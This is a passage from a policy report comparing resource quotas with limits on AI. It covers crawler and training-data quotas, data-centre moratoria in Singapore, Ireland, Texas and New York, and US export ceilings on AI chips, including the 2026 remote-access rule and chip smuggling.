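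Most of the conflict has shifted from crawling for training data to crawling for live answers. TollBit found that training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while crawls to answer users' questions rose by a third. Cloudflare, however, reported that training's share of classified crawler requests grew from 22% in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026. The two companies serve different sites and classify crawlers differently, so neither figure describes the whole web.

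Crawlers do use up server capacity. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of bots. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Human readers mostly want popular pages, which Wikimedia stores on servers near them. Crawlers read everything, so they often request obscure pages, which cost more to serve because only the central servers hold them. Crawler operators pay none of this cost, just as Gordon's fisherman ignored how much his boat reduced everyone else's catch.

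### What a data quota would need

None of these measures caps the total amount of text that a developer may use. To set such a cap, a government would first have to choose a unit. Tokens are the obvious choice, but one method of splitting a text can yield over twice as many tokens as another. A more serious problem is that a token from a textbook is worth more than one from a comment section, so developers would take the best text first, as whalers under the blue whale unit went after blue whales. The rules would also have to say whether reading a book four times counts once or four times, and whether text written by another model counts at all. If model-written text didn't count, a company could train one model on human text and use it to produce unlimited text for the next.

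The government would then need a register of what each developer had used. The closest existing record is the public summary of training data that the AI Act requires. Developers must list the web domains that supplied the most text, but they give amounts only in bands too broad to enforce a quota.

Checking the register would be harder still. Chowdhury's system would issue a signed receipt for every page, so both sides could prove what a site had delivered. As he points out, a receipt can't show what the developer did with the page afterwards, and a crawler that never identifies itself gets no receipt. An inspector could also estimate the number of tokens from the amount of computation used in training. Training takes about six arithmetic operations, or FLOP, per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token. If a model with 100 billion parameters took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to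 train, it must have processed about 10 trillion tokens. But the inspector couldn't tell from this whether those were 10 trillion different tokens or 2.5 trillion used four times, or whose text they came from.

Sammet and Wale proposed taxing training data instead in 2023, in an entry for an AI governance hackathon. They wanted to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, without hurting small specialised models. In its simplest form, the tax would be

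tax = rate × parameters × bytes of training data

The proposal's example sets the rate so that a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would owe $1 billion, while a medical model with 10 million parameters and 10 gigabytes of images would owe about $13. Splitting the data into batches would not lower the bill, because anyone training an existing model further would pay for the added data. Operators of AI chips would have to log how much data passed through the chips. The revenue could go to social programmes or safety research.

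The tax in the example depends heavily on how training data is defined. The 45 terabytes were the raw text that OpenAI gathered for GPT-3, and it kept about 570 gigabytes after filtering. If the tax applied only to the filtered text, the bill would drop from $1 billion to less than $13 million. The formula is also close to a tax on computing power, which also grows with parameters multiplied by data and is much easier to measure than text.

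On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the proposal appeared, one critic argued that a tax suits pollution because every driver does similar harm, whereas most of the danger in AI comes from the first company to build a more powerful model. Since perhaps twenty companies at most could do so, the critic suggested that governments could require a permit instead. Another critic pointed out that developers could train their models in a country without the tax, or train several smaller models and combine them. Sammet and Wale acknowledged that companies with existing models would gain an advantage because nobody could tax them retroactively.

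### New writing and old copies

Supporters argue that limits keep people writing. Websites used to let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent back readers, who saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. AI companies send back far fewer. In July 2025, Cloudflare counted about 38,000 pages crawled by Anthropic for each visitor it referred, about 1,100 for OpenAI and around five for Google. A year later, Anthropic's figure had fallen below 2,000. Visits from apps often go uncounted, so the true gap is smaller. In a Pew Research Center study of American adults, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't.

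Some evidence suggests that chatbots lead people to write less online. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. If similar declines happen widely, AI companies will have less new human text to train on, and the comparison with overfishing will become much closer.

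A limit on training would do little about the loss of posts on Stack Overflow. The programmers who stopped posting did so because ChatGPT could answer their questions, and it would have kept answering them even if Stack Overflow had then blocked every crawler. Paying sites when an AI uses their text in an answer deals with the loss more directly. If one publisher blocks crawlers and its competitors don't, it also gives up its place in AI search results to them.

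One argument against limits is that they protect the companies that copied the web while it was open. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found that many sites in a dataset of captioned images drawn from Common Crawl now block Common Crawl's crawler in robots.txt. Common Crawl respects the file, so the owners probably added the rule after their pages had been copied. Governments gave the first fishing quotas to those with a record of catching fish, and an opt-out that applies only to future copying similarly favors companies that already have the data.

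Newcomers also depend more on shared archives. In the survey of news sites, 75% blocked Common Crawl's crawler, more than blocked any other training crawler. Academics and small companies use Common Crawl's archive because they can't crawl the web themselves. Longpre and colleagues warned that restrictions aimed at commercial AI would also hurt research. Cloudflare estimates that Google, whose crawler few sites risk blocking, can reach about twice as much information as other leading AI companies.

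National limits can also help foreign competitors. Castro (2026), writing for a think tank in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, argues that strict rules will push AI development into more permissive countries. This kind of leakage weakened many of the older limits, and it is easier with text because a company abroad can copy a European website without moving anything.

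Owners block lesser-known developers less often than they block OpenAI, and the advantage of having old copies fades for news and other subjects that change quickly. The advantage lasts much longer for the basic knowledge in older books and web pages. A limit that covered existing copies as well as new ones would be fairer to newcomers, but it would require companies to disclose what they already hold.

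## 2019 to 2026: moratoria on new data centres

Companies can copy text from anywhere, but to train models on it they need data centres, which depend on local electricity, water and land. As data centres grew, some places ran short of these resources, and from 2019 governments began to pause or ration new construction. Most wanted to keep the resources for other users, and few were trying to slow AI.

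Electricity is usually the tightest limit on new data centres. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. A site with a supply of 50 megawatts (MW) can run about 36,000 of them, and uses as much power as roughly 40,000 American homes. Companies can often build a data centre in two or three years, but a high-voltage line may take a decade. A grid must also meet demand in the busiest hour of the year, so a large customer may have to wait even where power is plentiful most of the time. Data centres also need large plots of land near power lines and fibre-optic cables, and many evaporate water to cool their chips.

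These needs give local authorities control over the building, but not over the computing inside it. A council can refuse a building permit and a grid operator can refuse a connection without knowing what the chips will do. To limit a training run, an official would have to know what the chips were computing. A power meter shows how much electricity a site uses, but not whether it is training a model, answering users' questions or mining cryptocurrency. A developer who was refused permission to train a model in one county could also run the same job remotely in another.

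### Singapore: a pause, then a competition

Singapore's government approved 14 data centres on state land in the five years to early 2021, with a total capacity of 768 MW, compared with 12 totalling 307 MW in the previous five years. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021) gives these figures and cites the rapid increase as the reason for a temporary pause. The government told the industry about the pause in 2019. It stopped releasing state land for data centres and halted their development on existing state land. The state owns most of the land in Singapore, so it could act as a landlord, much as the United States controlled sealing on the Pribilof beaches.

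Companies in Singapore could still build data centres that the government had already authorised, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial*. By 2021 the country had more than 70 data centres with about 1,000 MW of capacity, according to the ministry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). They use over 7% of Singapore's electricity, according to Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application*.

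In July 2022 the government replaced the pause with a competition for new capacity. The Singapore Economic Development Board received more than 20 proposals and provisionally awarded about 80 MW to four winners, among them Microsoft and a partnership that included ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A second competition opened in December 2025 with at least 200 MW on offer and stricter conditions, described in Mondaq's *Singapore's Second Data Centre Call For Application*. At least half the power had to come from approved low-carbon sources, and a site's total power use could be at most 1.25 times that of its computers, down from 1.3 in the first round.

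In August 2026, four operators won 50 MW of data centre capacity each, again from more than 20 applicants, and will build on Jurong Island, according to The Business Times' *Digital Realty, STT GDC among data centre operators awarded 50 MW*. All four already ran data centres in Singapore (Koh, 2026, *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*).

The two competitions allocated 280 MW in the seven years after the pause began, little more than a third of what the government had approved in the five years to early 2021. But the government told parliament that it had set no upper limit on Singapore's total capacity in advance and worked within its resources and environmental commitments (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *MDDI's Response to PQ on Limits on Singapore’s Total Data Centre Capacity*, 2026). It fixes an amount for each round and decides afterwards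 whether to hold another.

### Ireland: connections only for those who bring power

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 14% in 2021. Most were around Dublin, where the grid was under the greatest strain. In November 2021 the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) told the grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if it was consistent with the electricity system's needs. The operators had to consider where the site was, whether it could generate its own power, and whether it could cut its demand when the grid ran short.

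The regulator had rejected a moratorium as inappropriate and contrary to government policy. According to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, the regulator's criteria were strict enough to amount to one. EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage network, indicated that it did not expect to connect more data centres in the Dublin area before 2028.

Irish data centres that already had connection agreements could keep adding computers, and data centres' share of the country's electricity rose to 22% by 2024. Ireland's total electricity demand has grown by 24% since 2015, according to Mondaq's *CRU sets out revised grid connection pathway for data centres*, and data centres account for most of that growth.

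The regulator replaced the 2021 rules in December 2025. New data centres can now connect to the grid only if they also generate power and supply it to homes and businesses, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025). The criteria for sites above 10 MVA (about 10 MW) include generation at or near the site that operators can switch on when needed, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026).

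Centres must also eventually match at least 80% of their yearly demand with additional renewable electricity from within Ireland. This requirement applies from 1 MVA, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026). A centre that draws 100 MW all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours, so it would need about 700 gigawatt-hours from new renewable sources. That would take roughly 270 MW of wind turbines running at an average of 30% of their capacity. The new policy limits data centres through these supply requirements and does not cap their total megawatts.

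### Texas: an audit of the queue

By August 2026, customers had asked to connect 474 gigawatts (GW) to the grid that serves most of Texas, about 90% of it for data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The grid's record demand, set that July, was 91 GW, according to Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026).

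On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott directed the grid operator, ERCOT, and the state's utility regulator to audit every data centre in the queue before any could proceed. He cited grid reliability, energy costs and local communities' water supply. His letter to the two agencies set no end date other than the completion of the audit. ERCOT suspended Batch Zero, its first group study of large customers, and stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more permission to switch on, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

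Centres that were already running could keep operating. The order probably also exempts about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid and sites that generate all their own power, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026).

Developers will probably never use much of the 474 GW they have requested, because they often apply for several sites before choosing one. ERCOT sorted the projects in September, and The National Law Review reports the results.

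| Provisional category | Projects | GW | Multiple of record demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier ("base load") | 204 | 66.4 | 0.7 |
| Second tier ("studied load") | 158 | 127.9 | 1.4 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 | 3.3 |

Even the top tier would need almost three-quarters as much power as the whole grid has ever supplied at once.

On 21 September Abbott added a second pause, on environmental permits. Some construction permits went through anyway, and the environmental agency then shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency resumed issuing permits in mid-November, before ERCOT published its findings. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion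 data centre.

The grid pause apparently remained in force on 28 November, since nobody had found an order lifting it by then. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and discuss it with the regulator a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and has promised to keep data centres on hold until legislators pass stricter laws.

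Texas had struggled to find out how much water data centres use, but 95% of the projects in the audit answered its survey of more than 250 questions. The public may learn much less, because by early December only six of the more than 400 projects were willing to have their own answers published.

### New York, Maine and the rest of the United States

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide moratorium in July 2026. Her executive order stops the state from issuing new environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 MW or more, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). It lasts up to a year, and officials will lift it once they finish new standards on energy, water and other effects. The state had 148 data centres in February but only six more in planning, and it had not attracted the largest ones. The order therefore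 probably stopped less construction than the Texas pause.

| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York executive order | July 2026 | Issued; lasts up to one year |
| New York legislature's one-year moratorium | June 2026 | Passed, but the governor issued her own order instead |
| Maine moratorium | April 2026 | Passed, then vetoed |
| Bills in at least a dozen states | 2026 | Little progress by July |
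| Texas pause on grid approvals | August 2026 | Apparently still in force in late November |
| Texas pause on environmental permits | September 2026 | Ended in November |

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed her state's bill because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed, according to AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026). Cities and counties have had more success with temporary bans, usually by using their power over land use. In August 2025 the city council of St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents fought a large project near the wells that supply the city's water. Oneonta, New York, has also adopted a ban.

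Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI. Congress has not enacted one, and President Donald Trump has warned states against regulating the industry.

Sanders's proposal is unusual among data-centre moratoria because it targets AI itself, as do ceilings on chip exports and proposed treaties on computing power. The pauses in New York and Texas depend on officials completing local standards and audits, regardless of what AI systems can do by then. The Texas order also covers cloud storage and cryptocurrency mines. Singapore even used its second competition to strengthen its position as a centre for AI.

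### Where the building goes instead

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, is the best-known case of leakage. Morgan Lewis' *Singapore announces data center capacity allocation call* (2026) attributes global technology firms' interest in Johor to Singapore's scarce land, strict planning controls and environmental rules. By February 2025, Johor had 11 projects with a total capacity of 2,248 MW, according to The Star's *Data centres in Malaysia use 434.5 megawatts, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025). That was more than twice Singapore's capacity in 2021.

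Singapore's pause probably doesn't explain all of this. Even if Singapore had approved all 768 MW in the three years before the pause, the same pace over the next six years would have added about 1,500 MW, two-thirds of Johor's total. Worldwide demand for AI computing also rose sharply after 2022, and construction in Singapore is among the most expensive in the world. Much of Johor's capacity was not yet in use, since data centres across Malaysia were drawing only 434.5 MW at the end of 2024.

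Companies may not need to leave Texas. Elizabeth Whitney points out in *The grid's woes just got bigger in Texas* that Abbott paused grid connections but not construction, and she expects more developers to build their own power plants. A site running only on its own gas turbines has no backup if one fails, so she thinks most owners will eventually ask for a connection. The grid operator would then have to fit in a huge customer that was already running and that it had no chance to plan for.

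Several gas and power-equipment companies also expect the pause to increase demand for on-site generation, according to New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls*. They profit from that demand, and neither they nor Whitney say how many projects changed because of the order. If the shift happens, it will relieve the grid but do little for neighbours, because residents have also objected to pollution from gas generators and to the use of local water.

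### Who pays and who waits

Residents' most common complaint is about electricity bills. A utility that builds a power line for a data centre may spread the cost over all its customers, who keep paying if the data centre never opens. Texas's sales tax exemptions for data centres also cost taxpayers an estimated $14.6 million in the 2014–2015 budget period and are projected to cost them $3.3 billion in 2028–2029, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026). In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities.

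Reason, a libertarian magazine, says many fears about data centres' water and energy use have been disproven. That claim is too sweeping for Texas, where the state didn't have the figures to check it. A data centre's water use also depends heavily on its cooling system, so a harmless project in one town is weak evidence about the next town's.

Developers reply that communities need the jobs and investment. Jay Neveloff, a property lawyer quoted in *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Coen, 2026), argues that officials can deal with safety concerns without a moratorium and that any state imposing one "will be left behind". But many Texas developers and power companies welcomed the audit, because it could remove speculative projects ahead of them in the queue. Grid operators also have an interest in removing these projects, since they cannot sensibly plan new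 lines for hundreds of gigawatts of demand that may never arrive.

A government can also deal with much of the cost through prices. In November 2026 the Texas regulator's staff proposed a standard contract under which large customers would pay the full cost of their connection facilities and pay for a minimum amount of demand. The contract would protect other customers if a project used less power than promised, but it would not reduce a site's noise or increase its water supply.

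The best argument for a pause is that officials need time to write rules before companies build. That argument applies better to New York than to Texas, where regulators had already approved a new process for large customers in June. ERCOT was due to announce on 7 August how it had classified the first projects, but Abbott's order led it to postpone the study four days before that date.

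## 2022 to 2026: ceilings on exports of AI chips

State and local governments can decide whether a company builds a data centre, but not who uses the chips inside it. Since October 2022 the US federal government has tried to control who uses the most powerful AI chips by limiting exports, mainly to keep them from Chinese companies and China's armed forces. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips. The factories that make them are mostly in Taiwan but depend on American technology, and the US government claims legal authority over what they make with it. Nvidia may therefore need an American licence to sell a chip in Malaysia, even if the chip has never been in the United States.

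The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes export rules and issues licences. In 2022 it required a licence to send China any chip that both computed fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as its leading models but had slower connections. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales by dropping connection speed from the test. BIS also limited performance density, a chip's computing power divided by its area, so that buyers could not avoid the rule by combining many smaller chips. It extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop companies from routing chips through them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

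### Measuring chips in TPP

The rules express a chip's computing power as its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Chips can do more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, and multiplying the speed by the length in bits makes the results comparable. The customs broker Gomsa (2026) reproduces an example in which a chip reaches the 2023 threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If the two calculations give different scores, the higher one counts. The rules ignore the doubled speeds that manufacturers often advertise, which assume that the chip can skip zeros.

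Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The United States has set limits of 790 million and 12 million on aggregate TPP, the sum of many chips' TPP.

| Chip | TPP | Chips in 790 million TPP | Chips in 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | about 5,000 | 158,000 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | about 15,800 | 50,000 | 760 |
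| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 38,000 | 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 22,000 | 330 |

TPP measures arithmetic but not memory. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,400, well below the threshold, but its memory delivered data faster than the H100's. Running a trained model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so TPP understated the H20's usefulness. The blue whale unit had a similar weakness because it measured only oil. BIS began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, and the Trump administration allowed sales again that summer.

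### An allocation for every country

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports to most of the world. The United States and 18 allies were largely exempt. BIS would normally refuse exports to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country, from Iceland to India, received the same allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that BIS would normally approve licences up to that amount and refuse them beyond it.

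BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) introduced exceptions alongside the caps. A buyer could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these chips did not count towards its country's allocation. Data-centre operators that met strict security standards could apply for approved status. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), approved operators' chips did not count either. An approved operator from outside the allied group received its own allocation in each host country, of up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

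The caps therefore restricted who could build large data centres more than they restricted the number of chips in a country. A government that wanted more than 50,000 H100s could invite an approved operator, probably an American one. BIS planned to publish a running total for each country, much as CITES had published its caviar quotas.

Fifty thousand H100s need about 70 megawatts of power, including cooling, which is small by 2026 standards. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counted about 700,000 H100-equivalents of computing power added between January and October 2026 at sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. That is seven times the combined three-year allocations of Malaysia and Indonesia, although approved operators could have installed some of it outside the caps.

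Companies had until mid-May 2025 to comply. Days before the deadline, after protests from the industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, but BIS never applied the caps, so they provide no evidence of how well a worldwide allocation would work.

### Half of American purchases

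In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the conditions in January. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This covered the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's newer B200.

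The exporter also has to show that the aggregate TPP it sends to China and Macau is at most 50% of the aggregate TPP that American customers have received of the same product since its launch. This caps exports of a product at half the number of chips American customers have received, so if they had received a million H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000.

Unlike a catch limit, this ceiling rises with American sales. It doesn't limit Nvidia's output, and for every two more H200s sold to American data centres, Nvidia can export one more to China. But most large American buyers now want newer chips, so the ceiling probably rises slowly.

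The exports must also not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips or divert factory capacity from American customers. In a severe shortage, this condition could stop sales to China long before they reached the limit of half of American purchases. The exporter must also describe the buyer's security measures, list remote users in China and certain other countries, and confirm that no military organisation will use the chips. An independent American laboratory must check samples from every shipment.

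Few H200s had reached China by July 2026. Chinese companies also needed their own government's permission to import them, and Beijing wanted the companies to buy more Chinese chips. The 50% ceiling evidently did not keep sales low, just as the Antarctic catch limit of the early 1960s did not restrict the fleets, which could not catch enough to reach it.

The January rule also treated a Chinese company more strictly abroad than at home. BIS might approve H200s for the company's data centre in China but kept a presumption of denial for one in Malaysia. ChinaTalk reported that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without a decision.

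### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could get around the limits by renting computing time on chips abroad instead of buying their own. As BIS tightened its rules, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Operators there installed the chips and rented them to Chinese customers over the internet.

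For years, Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad appeared to be legal. BIS had told companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the bureau had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, which suggests officials thought they needed more authority. The limit on exports had moved the chips to another country without keeping Chinese companies from using them, much as limits on hunting seals on land had moved the hunt out to sea.

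ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supplied about a fifth of all China's AI computing power in November 2026. They made up about a third of the computing power in clusters large enough to train leading models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The newsletter describes these figures as only illustrative. Its April estimate of the rented share of all computing power, made with an earlier model, was more than a third.

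The rented chips were also among the best available. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese companies had trained six of their leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. The companies could not legally buy these chips, so they must have rented or smuggled them.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on remote access that took effect three days later. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran, as well as Macau. The rule also covers the foreign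 subsidiaries of these companies.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or about one megawatt of data-centre power. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies were renting 1.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly 1,600 times as many. But 760 H100s are still enough to train a large model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million H800 chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, which 760 similar chips could supply in about five months.

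An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a large cluster among several buildings, because the rule adds up the computing power of linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the threshold and the way the rule combines sites key issues for public comment. The rule also applies to chips already installed. An owner that starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs BIS's permission, even if it took no part in the original purchase.

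Suppliers must ask for evidence that the data centre has checked who owns its customers. If the operator cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use. Using an intermediary does little to avoid the rule, since it also covers a customer from another country that trains or provides models for a Chinese company.

BIS can license amounts above the 12 million TPP ceiling case by case, and it has published no criteria for doing so. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year, according to ChinaTalk. The ceiling will be close to 760 H100s if BIS refuses nearly all of these applications and could disappear if it approves most.

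The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies' own data centres there are exempt if the exporter reports its shipments monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and its country allocations.

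Two exceptions could weaken the rule. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, and expects officials to clarify this. Operators also need no licence for computing that customers use only to recommend products or content, if someone files a report with BIS. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from one customer with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance, whose app recommends videos. The analyst Chris McGuire warned that a broad reading would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

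BIS might also apply the exception narrowly. Katten notes that the rule exempts recommendation systems, but that its introduction suggests operators serving them will need a licence after 90 days. An inspector cannot easily check what a customer is computing, because the same chips can rank videos and train chatbots.

### Was renting illegal all along?

BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rules, which required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now says the requirement always covered some rentals, including those where a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rules under this interpretation to report themselves.

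*BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks the claim, because companies had reasonably believed that they could rent out chips. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past rentals contestable. WilmerHale questions how far existing law lets BIS regulate a service that a foreign company provides outside the United States. Courts have not settled the question, but operators may comply anyway because BIS can deny them future chips.

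That threat is probably the main way to enforce the rule abroad. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so an operator that loses access to new ones will eventually lose customers. BIS may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them or requiring more licences, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

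### How many chips do smugglers move?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median is nearly three times the three-year allocation that a country such as India would have received.

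AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short summary of work by the research firm of that name, puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, a newer and much larger figure. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about 1.1 million H100s. The conversion is rough because newer chips do more computing per watt. The summary also does not break the total down by year or by route. But if the figure is even approximately right, illegal routes have supplied far more than legal sales of H200s have.

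In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to send China at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Trump announced his decision to allow H200 sales the same day. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China, in a case involving about $2.5 billion of sales. Cases like these show that large-scale smuggling occurs but, like ivory seizures, they cannot show how much investigators have missed.

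### The Megaspeed affair

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect that it helped China obtain restricted chips, and the Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. Megaspeed once planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia, according to ChinaTalk. That could power about 49,000 H100s, almost the whole allocation Malaysia would have had under the AI Diffusion Rule.

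Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman associated with Megaspeed. American intelligence agencies reportedly suspected her of links to China's Ministry of State Security. ITWeb's *Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia CEO* notes that nobody has independently established these links and that China rejects the allegation.

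Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO on 23 November after pressure from Trump, who called his own intervention "very important", according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. NDTV's *Jensen Huang Is Nvidia Chief Again* reports that Trump also said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but that Nvidia should continue investigating its own compliance with export controls. Nvidia has set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls, and congressional committees are still investigating.

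### Doubts about enforcement

Critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of delaying a crackdown on chip diversion. House Democrats have asked for records that might show whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

BIS (2026) announced that the November rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. The department that must now enforce the rule may have been the least willing to issue it.

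BIS has also had few staff for this work. In 2025 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The new rule adds licence applications, ownership checks and monthly reports, and ChinaTalk says that BIS was already taking much longer to process licences than a few years earlier. Another difficulty is that Trump's H200 arrangement gives the government a share of the revenue from the exports that BIS is supposed to restrict.

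Other governments could supply some of the missing information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could then compare these disclosures with exporters' reports. This check would depend on honest answers, and it wouldn't find data centres that hide altogether.

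### The first weeks of the new rule

The rule was apparently unchanged in early December, and companies could comment on it until mid-January 2027. Operators that already rented more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries have until 17 February to obtain a licence. Shipments that were on their way when the rule took effect fall under the old rules if completed by 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

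Some companies have delayed or cancelled AI cloud business without waiting for licences, with a total of $12.58 billion since the rule, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by AIAIAI.FYI. Oracle had already cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, after American officials raised concerns. Chinese companies may find other providers or return once BIS begins issuing licences, so these cancellations do not prove that they have less computing power.

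The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs made abroad. A factory now needs a licence to deliver certain advanced chips to designers that BIS has not approved or authorised. TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. Holland & Knight expects disruption for designers in Israel too, because companies there cannot qualify for automatic authorisation.

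### Who gets the chips

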